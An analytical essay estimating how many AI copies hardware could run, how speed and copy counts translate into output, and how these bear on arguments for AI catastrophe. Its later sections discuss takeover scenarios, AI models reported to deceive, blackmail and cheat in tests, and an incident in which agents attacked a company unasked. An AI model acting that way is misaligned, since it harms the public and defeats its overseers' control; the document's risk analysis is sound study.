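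Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Counting AGIs* quotes his reasoning about speed, that AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. These rates cover only text, and an agent that writes a page in 20 seconds can still take longer than a person to book a train ticket. Amodei partly allows for this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he repeats the claim but says the physical world and other software may slow the copies down.

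His figure of "millions" is plausible for a somewhat larger training run than the one above. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds takes about 33 tokens a second. At that pace, the uncorrected estimate rises from 104,000 copies to about 310,000. A run that used several times as many training tokens in the same 100 days would raise it to a million or more, though the corrections would then reduce it.

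Epoch's 2025 estimate starts from use instead of training. It puts OpenAI's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day, then divides by the tokens that would match one person's working day. Epoch has two ways of estimating that second number:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. This gives 80 million digital workers.
- GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on tasks from METR that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. This gives between 2.4 and 24 million.

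Epoch combines them to estimate 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. METR's tasks seem the better basis because they allow a comparison of finished work. Even so, the estimate covers only tasks that the models can do, and the chips it counts were already in use serving customers. Dividing the chips' computing power by the brain's estimated computing power would give only about 100,000 workers. Epoch calls this 500 times fewer, but its own figures show a gap of about 70 times.

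AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, projects that the leading company will be running about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027. Each would think at 50 times human speed, and together they would need only 6% of the company's computing power. The forecast relies on large gains in efficiency and on chips specialised for running models. The 50-fold figure is based on 500 words a second for each copy and 10 for a person. With Epoch's lower estimate of human thinking speed, the same copies would be 79 times as fast as a person.

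The most recent and most direct of these estimates is from October 2026, when Epoch calculated how many agents would fit in the high-speed memory of AI chips shipped through 2027. It estimated that these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

| Estimate | Number | Hardware counted |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, 2022 | Several hundred million copies for a year | Hardware that trained the first human-level system |
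| Amodei, 2024 | Millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed | One training cluster of about 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 7 million digital workers | OpenAI's chips for running models |
| AI 2027, 2025 | 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed | 6% of one company's computing power |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 33–171 million agents | AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 |

People also disagree about how the number of copies will change as training runs grow. Suppose a future run uses 10,000 times as much computing as today's, over the same number of days. If the developer makes the model 100 times larger and trains it on 100 times as many tokens, which is roughly Davidson's approach, the hardware can run 100 times as many copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected better algorithms to keep the computing needed for each token about the same, in which case the hardware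 can run 10,000 times as many copies. *Counting AGIs* also tries a fixed ratio between the computing used for training and the computing used per token, which leaves the number of copies unchanged, but finds this the least convincing of its methods.

The estimate also depends on how fast a person is assumed to work. *Counting AGIs* considers rates from 1.16 tokens a second, a person's typing speed, to 13.33, Davidson's deliberately generous allowance for writing, thinking and speaking together. Using these rates and two assumptions about how many of GPT-4's weights are active, its estimates for GPT-4 alone range from 52,000 to 5.9 million.

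### Growth in effective compute

Today's numbers will go out of date quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms, then round the product, 11.25, down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. For every copy of a current model that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive.

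This extrapolation applies to models with today's abilities. Genewein and colleagues point out that more capable models may need much more computing power per copy, and that developers may use much of the growth in computing power for research or simulations.

The growth in spending looks especially hard to sustain. If spending grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, it would multiply by about 9,500. According to Epoch, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was already 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026. At that growth rate, it would exceed today's US GDP within five years, so growth would have to slow unless AI had first made the economy far larger.

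Genewein and colleagues also calculate that, even without any growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would make a fixed piece of AI work at least four times cheaper each year, or about a million times cheaper in ten years. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000. A factor of a million is more believable for planning than 10 billion, though it too requires progress to continue for a decade.

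Recent hardware growth has been slightly faster than Genewein and colleagues assume. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total capacity to run agents, across all AI chips sold, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while their peak arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. Genewein and colleagues' two hardware factors together give 3.75. But much of the increase in capacity came from one new generation of Nvidia chips. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites Epoch's calculations that a GB300 chip can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200, and that the next generation will add a factor of only about 2.2. Epoch therefore expects slower growth. When Epoch checked one of these calculated capacities against a real model, the chips achieved about half of it.

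### Agents in use

Counts of the agents running at once are much harder to find than estimates of capacity. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 at a time on one of its platforms. That is far below the millions in the estimates above, but it covers only one platform and counts agents in use rather than agents the hardware could support.

Tom's Hardware reports that AI agents overtook people in token use on OpenRouter in February 2026 and were using about five times as many tokens by August. Over those six months, agents' use grew 14-fold and people's grew 2.8-fold. OpenRouter infers which customers are agents from signs such as how often they call tools, and its data cover only its own traffic, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

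### How copying differs from hiring

The world's largest employer has about 2.1 million employees, by Epoch's count, and took decades to recruit and train them. A company that expands by hiring also has to choose from the people available, who vary in skill. An operator with enough chips can load its best model on all of them, and every copy is equally skilled.

Copies can also share what they learn once they are running. Suppose 10,000 customer-service agents encounter a new type of fraud. A company with human staff would write a notice and hold training sessions, and some people might still forget. The operator of a model can train it on examples of the fraud and send the new weights to every server, which updates all 10,000 agents together. Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies can also combine what they learn by averaging the weight changes computed from each copy's experience.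 They caution that a record of someone else's decisions does not always teach a system what would have happened if it had acted differently.

The same process spreads mistakes. If 10,000 human clerks each have an independent 1% chance of missing a particular forged invoice, about 100 will pay it. If a model consistently misreads that invoice, all 10,000 copies may pay it, and a criminal who finds the weakness can use it everywhere. A bad update can put such a flaw in every copy on the same day. Giving the copies different instructions and notes will make them behave somewhat differently but won't remove a fault in the weights.

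### What caps the number

The supply of chips is one limit on how many copies can run at once. Chip makers need high-speed memory and a specialised process for joining it to the processor. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, by value, according to Epoch AI. An operator that wants more chips must therefore compete with existing buyers for these parts. Memory is particularly important for agents because they keep long records, and the manufacturer Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Customers also compete for the finished chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

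The chips also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts.

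Epoch's 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers on 480,000 H100 equivalents comes to about 15 per chip. At that rate, the New Carlisle data centre could support around 10 million. Dwarkesh Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that renting a gigawatt of computing costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year. That works out at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a year for each digital worker, or about $19,000 to $25,000 using the bottom of Epoch's range. Both figures are well below a software engineer's salary, but a digital worker can do only the work that the model is capable of.

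How many of the possible copies are worth running depends on the cost per task. Epoch estimated that an hour's debugging, for which an engineer might earn $50 to $100, cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Harder work can cost more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on an AI safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the performance gap the problem set, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At the agents' rate of about $22.50 an hour each, running 104,000 copies around the clock would cost about $20 billion a year, so their work would have to be worth at least that much to the operator.

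## Working out what extra speed and extra copies achieve

Running an AI ten times as fast and running ten times as many copies both produce ten times as many tokens, but they don't always achieve the same thing. Suppose a proof has a thousand steps, each of which depends on the one before. A copy that works ten times as fast finishes in a tenth of the time, but nine extra copies don't help. If the job is to translate a thousand separate letters, either approach cuts the time to about a tenth.

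For work that consists only of thinking, extra speed is at least as useful as extra copies. One copy running at ten times the speed can do the work of ten ordinary copies by doing their jobs one after another, as long as it can keep track of them all. The reverse isn't always true, but ten ordinary copies cost less to run.

### Speed and the waiting that remains

Most projects also involve waiting for an experiment to finish, a part to arrive or a manager to reply. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

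G = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

- w is the share of the original time that doesn't get any faster.
- s is how many times faster the rest becomes.

Suppose a 100-day project includes 20 days of waiting. If the 80 days of work go 50 times as fast, they take 1.6 days. The whole project then takes 21.6 days, so it finishes about 4.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave the 20 days of waiting, so no speed gives more than a fivefold gain.

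| Speed-up of the rest | 5% waiting | 20% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 times | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Once the machine is fast, reducing the waiting helps much more than further speed. Cutting the 20 days to 10 would bring the project down to 11.6 days, an 8.6-fold speedup. We can therefore infer little about a schedule from a high speed ratio on individual tasks unless we also know how much of the schedule those tasks take up. Time people spend reviewing the work belongs in w unless it can be sped up too.

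### Copies and diminishing returns

Amdahl was writing about adding processors, and his law limits copies in the same way if w is the share of the work that nobody can divide. Economists who model research often use a different form, in which every extra worker adds less than the one before:

Y = n^λ

The output of many copies can be modelled as Y = n^λ, where Y is output relative to one copy, n is the number of copies, and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many copies produce 10 times the output, and 10 times as many produce about 3.2 times the output. Returns diminish because workers duplicate one another's efforts, do the easiest parts first and spend time keeping each other informed. Copies of one model may duplicate more work than people do, since they are likely to produce the same ideas.

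An operator has to weigh this against speed. The table below uses the earlier example of eight chips that can run one fast copy or a thousand slow ones. Multiplying the speed of each copy by n^λ gives the speed, in tokens per second, at which a single copy would have to write to achieve as much as all the copies together.

| Copies on the chips | Speed of each | Work divides perfectly (λ = 1) | λ = 0.5 | Work cannot be divided (λ = 0) |
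|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,255 | 1,255 | 1,255 | 1,255 |
| 10 | 1,067 | 10,667 | 3,373 | 1,067 |
| 100 | 427 | 42,667 | 4,267 | 427 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 60,952 | 1,927 | 61 |

A thousand copies are best for the thousand letters, and one is best for the proof. At a power of 0.5, a hundred copies achieve more than twice as much as a thousand on the same hardware. An operator should therefore often run fewer copies than the hardware allows.

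How much extra copies achieve depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams of up to four. It tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

On financial analysis, the best team structure raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study news and regulation, another could read the company's filings and a third could assess its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. On Plancraft, where agents make objects in the game Minecraft, every team structure scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall.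 In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting.

Across all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied so much that this average is nearly useless. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because they had little left to gain and coordination still added overhead.

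This is good evidence about whether to divide a job among agents, but weaker evidence about what more hardware would add, because each agent in a team had only part of the budget. Four agents with a full budget each might have done better. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also at least a year old.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams of agents on building web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Token use per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. But tokens measure how much computation the agents use, not how long they take, so a team of twenty might still finish first.

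### Many attempts at one problem

Copies help most when they can all try the same problem separately and it costs almost nothing to check an answer. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5% chance per attempt, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, and 90 attempts give 99%.

Extra attempts are worth much less without a good way to check the answers. Fifty attempts with a 5% success rate yield an average of 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones, and an expert who needs an hour for each would spend more than a working week checking them all. An automatic checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers would do reasonably well here, since about 16% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. But if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, about 91% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The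 checker therefore has to be more reliable when the problem is harder.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in teams whose separate answers were joined together without any agent comparing them. Those teams averaged 37.0% across the tasks, while single agents averaged 46.6%.

Software can check mathematical proofs almost perfectly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and software verifies every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

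Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Most of the others | 0 of 172 | None |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. About eleven times as much money therefore bought 2.5 times as many solved problems, as if the number solved rose with spending to the power of about 0.4. This is a rough guide, because Epoch varied the budgets and the agent's set-up as well as the number of attempts. Each solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so longer attempts may have mattered more than repeated ones.

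As with METR's software tasks, an average success rate would be misleading here. If each of the 172 attempts on the unsolved problems had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of all of them failing would have been about 1 in 7,000. The real chance on most of those problems must be much lower, and may be zero. After 32 runs of GPT-5 on an earlier set of mathematics problems, Epoch AI similarly concluded that the model would not solve many more of them with another 100 tries.

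A better model can change this. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI, 2026). OpenAI may have used a stronger model, a much larger budget or both. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that companies often announce successes without the failures or the costs, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate.

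Putting work into a form that software can check may also take more effort than the work itself. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

### A large software project

Software is the other field where checking can take little effort, because programmers write tests that run automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using copies of Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. The project took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing, with around 64 copies running at its peak.

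The copies got in each other's way at first. Within two minutes of the start, one set aside unfinished changes in the shared folder, another restored them and a third discarded them. Sumner banned the commands they had used and divided the copies among four folders. For each copy that wrote code, two others saw only the finished change and had to find faults in it.

He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, so the copies finished roughly 33 times sooner. The speedup came mostly from the number of copies. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, while 64 copies running day and night for 11 days would work about 16,900, so each copy did only about a third as much per hour as an engineer. Even if the copies sat idle two thirds of the time, their output per working hour would only have matched an engineer's.

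Amdahl's law applies here too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days. Most of the remaining time went on making the new code compile and pass its tests, so instant translation would have shortened the project from 11 days to about nine.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and nobody can check his estimate of a year. The project also suited AI unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, its 1,448 files were easy to divide up, and it already had tests that make over a million checks. Even so, the new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

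### From more code to more software

Ordinary software development shows much smaller gains in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and compared how their activity changed. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone.

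The gain shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total downloads didn't rise. IT Brew reports a wider gap for the agents that work alongside developers, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how strong this effect is. If A is the amount of AI work, H is the amount of human work, both start at 1 and both matter equally, then:

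Output = ((A^−3 + H^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

The −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling the AI work raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and even an unlimited amount adds almost nothing more unless people also do more. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the ceiling on output would be higher if human work had a smaller starting weight.

Developers who adopt a tool may already be planning a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. Matching reduces this problem but can't remove it. The download figures are also weak evidence of a bottleneck in production, since people have limited time to try new apps, however many are released. The gap between code changes and releases is stronger evidence because developers control both.

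### When the work is AI research

AI research differs from other work because its results can speed up the next round of research. A better model helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which help them train a still better model and run more copies of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the help researchers get from models has changed at the company. In 2021 people wrote the code themselves, from 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 agents were editing whole files.

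A loop like this doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further discoveries become harder. The result is a *reproduction number*, like the one for an epidemic. If it is 0.5, an improvement worth 10 points leads to another worth 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total approaching 20. If it is 1.1, the same improvement leads to others worth 11, 12.1, 13.3 and so on, each larger than the last.

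According to the paper, the number could pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress could also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example if companies are buying more chips. A steep rise in test scores is therefore not enough to show that AI research is speeding itself up.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break the loop into links. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength, so one weak link can offset several strong ones. Suppose that 1% more capable models increase research work by 2%, but 1% more research work speeds up algorithmic progress by only 0.2%. Multiplying these two elasticities gives 0.4.

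Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but seems to be getting stronger. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their estimates very loose and a first draft. They are least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code doesn't settle this, because it measures AI's share of the code and not how much faster better algorithms arrive.

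The paper also allows that AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. A fast loop inside the laboratories could then have limited effects outside them.

### Whether the bottlenecks will last

Some people expect bottlenecks to keep the gains small. An AI laboratory that gets ten times as many artificial researchers but no more chips has a tenth as many chips for each researcher's experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether computing power and research labour are substitutes or complements. If they are complements, extra researchers mostly wait for chips, but if they are substitutes, extra researchers can make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

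AI may also find the easy improvements and then run out of them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest jumps at first, but a person still has to pick everything higher up.

Others expect people to remove the bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues point out that if AI makes most cognitive work cheap, the tasks that still need humans become a bigger obstacle, and the pressure to automate them grows. Sumner did something like this when he gave most of the code review to other copies of Claude. Even partial success would matter, because by Amdahl's law, reducing the waiting from 20% of a project to 5% raises the maximum speedup from 5 times to 20.

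The present evidence favours the first view for ordinary software, where a large increase in code has led to a modest increase in releases. It is much weaker evidence that this pattern will continue, because the tools that work on their own are new and companies may still be reorganising around them. For AI research, METR's note considers shortages of data, computing power and experiments, finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

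Several measurements would help to decide between the two views:

- **Releases compared with code.** If the next generation of tools raises code changes again but leaves the gain in releases near 30%, the human bottleneck is holding. If releases start to catch up, people are finding ways around it.
- **The length of whole projects.** A company could record how long each project spends waiting, and for what. If AI shortens the tasks but the waits stay the same, further speed will add little.
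- **Research with the number of chips held constant.** If a laboratory runs ten times as many AI researchers on the same experimental hardware and its algorithms improve no faster, computing power is the limit.
- **What carries over to the next model.** *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* suggests measuring how well improvements pass into successor systems, how long each development cycle takes and how quickly further progress gets harder.

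Outsiders can make the first measurement from public data, but the last two depend on records that the AI companies hold. According to METR's note, the companies released useful data in 2026, including in the model card for Anthropic's Mythos, but could release a lot more.

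## Judging what speed and number add to the case for risk

A team of copies that can rewrite a large program in eleven days could presumably also search one for security holes in eleven days. That alone doesn't make a catastrophe likely. The case for risk has several steps, and it is easier to judge when they are listed separately:

1. AI systems reach roughly human skill at most work that people do on a computer.
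2. Soon afterwards, operators can run many copies, each working faster than a person.
3. Together, the copies can do things that no person or company can do, including things that would cause a catastrophe.
4. Some copies act against what most people want, either because of tendencies they picked up in training or because someone orders them to.
5. People cannot respond in time.

Speed and number support some of these premises much more than others.

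| Premise | What speed adds | What number adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human skill | Nothing | Very little |
| 2. Many fast copies | Half of the premise | The other half |
| 3. Joint power | Finishes long chains of dependent steps sooner | Covers many tasks or targets at once |
| 4. Acting against people | Nothing | More chances for at least one copy to go wrong |
| 5. No time to respond | Less time between the first sign and the harm | More activity to watch |

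Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the five premises probabilities of 90%, 90%, 30%, 10% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The product is about 1.2%. If evidence about speed and number leads this person to raise the third to 80% and the fifth to 90%, the product rises to 5.8%, nearly five times as high. It can't exceed 10% unless they also raise the fourth, which is still at 10%.

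The number of copies does affect the fourth premise in one way, by increasing the chance that at least one attempts something harmful. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year, a million copies would have a 63% chance of at least one attempt. Copies of the same model aren't independent, though, so a flaw may affect nearly all of them or none. A single copy attempting harm is also a much smaller problem than a million copies acting together.

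### How the argument changed

The best-known early version comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities (Good, 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

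His argument depends on how well the machine thinks, but it compares the machine with a single person. Companies with thousands of staff design modern chips and AI models, so a machine could outthink each employee and still do worse than the company. Copies help the machine match the company, because an operator who has one such machine can soon have thousands.

Good writes in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition concerns the machine's behaviour, so making the machine faster or copying it does nothing to meet the condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that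 Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

Bostrom's 2014 book described in more detail what such a machine might do. Cold Takes summarises the abilities he called cognitive superpowers, which include improving AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money and developing weapons. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, and that many different goals would give a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The first claim means we can't count on an intelligent machine to be kind, but it doesn't show that an unkind one is likely, so the fourth premise depends more on the second.

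In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) restated the case for risk from systems built with deep learning, using four premises: people will build AIs more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will therefore gain power and control. Copying supports the first and last premises but not the middle two, on which Ngo's argument depends most heavily. The five-step version above does not require the AIs to have large-scale goals of their own, because an AI workforce without such goals can still be dangerous if the wrong person commands it.

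In 2022 Karnofsky considered whether AIs could overthrow humanity without superintelligence. He asked readers to suppose that AIs with roughly human abilities were, "for some weird reason", coordinating to do so. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack our civilisation using only the internet. Each AI might earn as much as a well-paid engineer or trader, and they could spend the money on hardware to run more copies. Eventually they might outnumber people and control more resources.

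Karnofsky's version of the third premise rests almost entirely on speed and number, so its strength depends on the population estimate. He assumed several hundred million copies. The earlier worked example, with 13,000 copies, gave about 137,000 human-equivalents, which is more like one very large company than a rival civilisation. A hostile company of that size could do terrible damage, but governments would have a reasonable chance of stopping it.

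Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. If operators ran millions or billions of human-level systems, each orders of magnitude faster than today's, they think it would be hard to deny that the whole was superintelligent. Part of the advantage would come from easier communication. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, but an AI chief executive could "in some quite literal sense" talk to every employee. A fully automated company might also pursue aims that none of its members has individually.

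Genewein and colleagues leave open how much identical copies gain from working as a group. Human teams benefit from members who know different things, whereas the specialists in today's AI teams are often the same model with different instructions. The researchers also point out that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, because some problems stay hard however much computing power is available and some experiments can't be sped up.

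In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) relies more on recent events than on projections. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He also cites the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same tendencies. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, one might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

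The incident is evidence for the fourth premise, since the agents did something their operator had not asked for. The botnet forecast concerns the third premise, and by September 2027 we will be able to tell whether it was right.

### Whether the aims would be harmful

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the important question is whether it would choose to. He rejects two confident answers to that question.

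One objection to the case for risk is that AIs will do what people ask because developers train them to, just as a robot vacuum cleaner never attacks its owner. Amodei replies that AI models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated, mostly in tests, and that training them is more like growing something than building it.

The opposite answer is that AIs will inevitably seek power. Power is useful for almost any task, so a system trained on many tasks may learn to seek it whatever the task. Amodei thinks this argument about incentives is too vague to count as proof. It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, while Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

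His own, more moderate view is that training produces many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might take its idea of how AIs behave from science fiction about robot rebellions, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat every other player. Testing might not reveal the behaviour, because models act differently in different circumstances.

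This seems the most defensible form of the fourth premise, because it doesn't require a theory of what all AIs must want. But it doesn't establish what share of models would turn out coherent and destructive, which could be one in ten or one in a million. Estimates of speed and number can't narrow that range, because they only help predict how much damage such a model could do.

### Three different dangers

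Amodei asks the reader to imagine advising a government when 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear in a new country. He says they could operate hundreds of times faster than us but then gives them only ten actions for each of ours, so his speed figures are best taken as illustrative. His five worries about this country can be grouped into three dangers by putting terrorists and dictators together and counting economic disruption as a kind of social change. Each danger requires a different version of the fourth premise.

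The AIs might act on their own with hostile aims, which is the danger Bostrom, Ngo and Karnofsky had in mind. This requires the AIs themselves to have harmful tendencies. It also requires either that many of them share those tendencies or that one gains control of enough hardware to multiply.

AI copies might do whatever their owner says, and someone with enough of them would need far fewer human accomplices to seize a state. In the past, this took the cooperation of thousands of people, some of whom could refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Terrorists could also use a few copies to make up for skills they lack.

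Here the fourth premise needs very little support, since we already know that some people want to seize power or kill strangers. We don't know whether such people can get hold of the copies and undo any training to refuse harmful orders. Protecting against this danger can also conflict with protecting against the first, because an AI that obeys every order won't rebel but will help with a coup if told to.

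**Change could outpace institutions.** Even if the country is peaceful and law-abiding, it might put a large share of the world's workers out of a job within a few years. This danger hardly depends on the fourth premise, because it can arise without any copy doing something its operator or the law forbids. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions would have to deal with a series of large problems much faster than they are designed to, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

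If ten years' worth of technical change arrived every year, a law that took two years to pass would be behind by twenty years' worth of change, at the old pace, when it took effect. Speed and number therefore add most to this danger, though it is the least likely of the three to kill everyone.

### Explosive growth and slow adoption

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion because it requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time. Suppose AI research doubles its own speed with each round of progress. If the first round takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, and so infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if each round is also twice as hard as the one before, every round takes 12 months and the explosion never happens. Ideas tend to get harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of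 computer chips took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The usual reply is that AI can also supply the extra researchers, but this sustains the explosion only while the reproduction number from the last section stays above 1. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained growth like this is a strong assumption, and they expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before it reaches infinity. They add that early measurements won't reliably show where the bend will come.

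Thorstad's objection seriously weakens Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It weakens Karnofsky's argument much less, because that argument requires many human-level copies but no explosion. Even if models never got better than the first human-level one, operators could keep buying chips to run more copies of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, as electricity was. Electricity took decades to raise productivity in factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. They also expect that people will stay in control and that more and more of their work will be specifying what AI should do and monitoring it.

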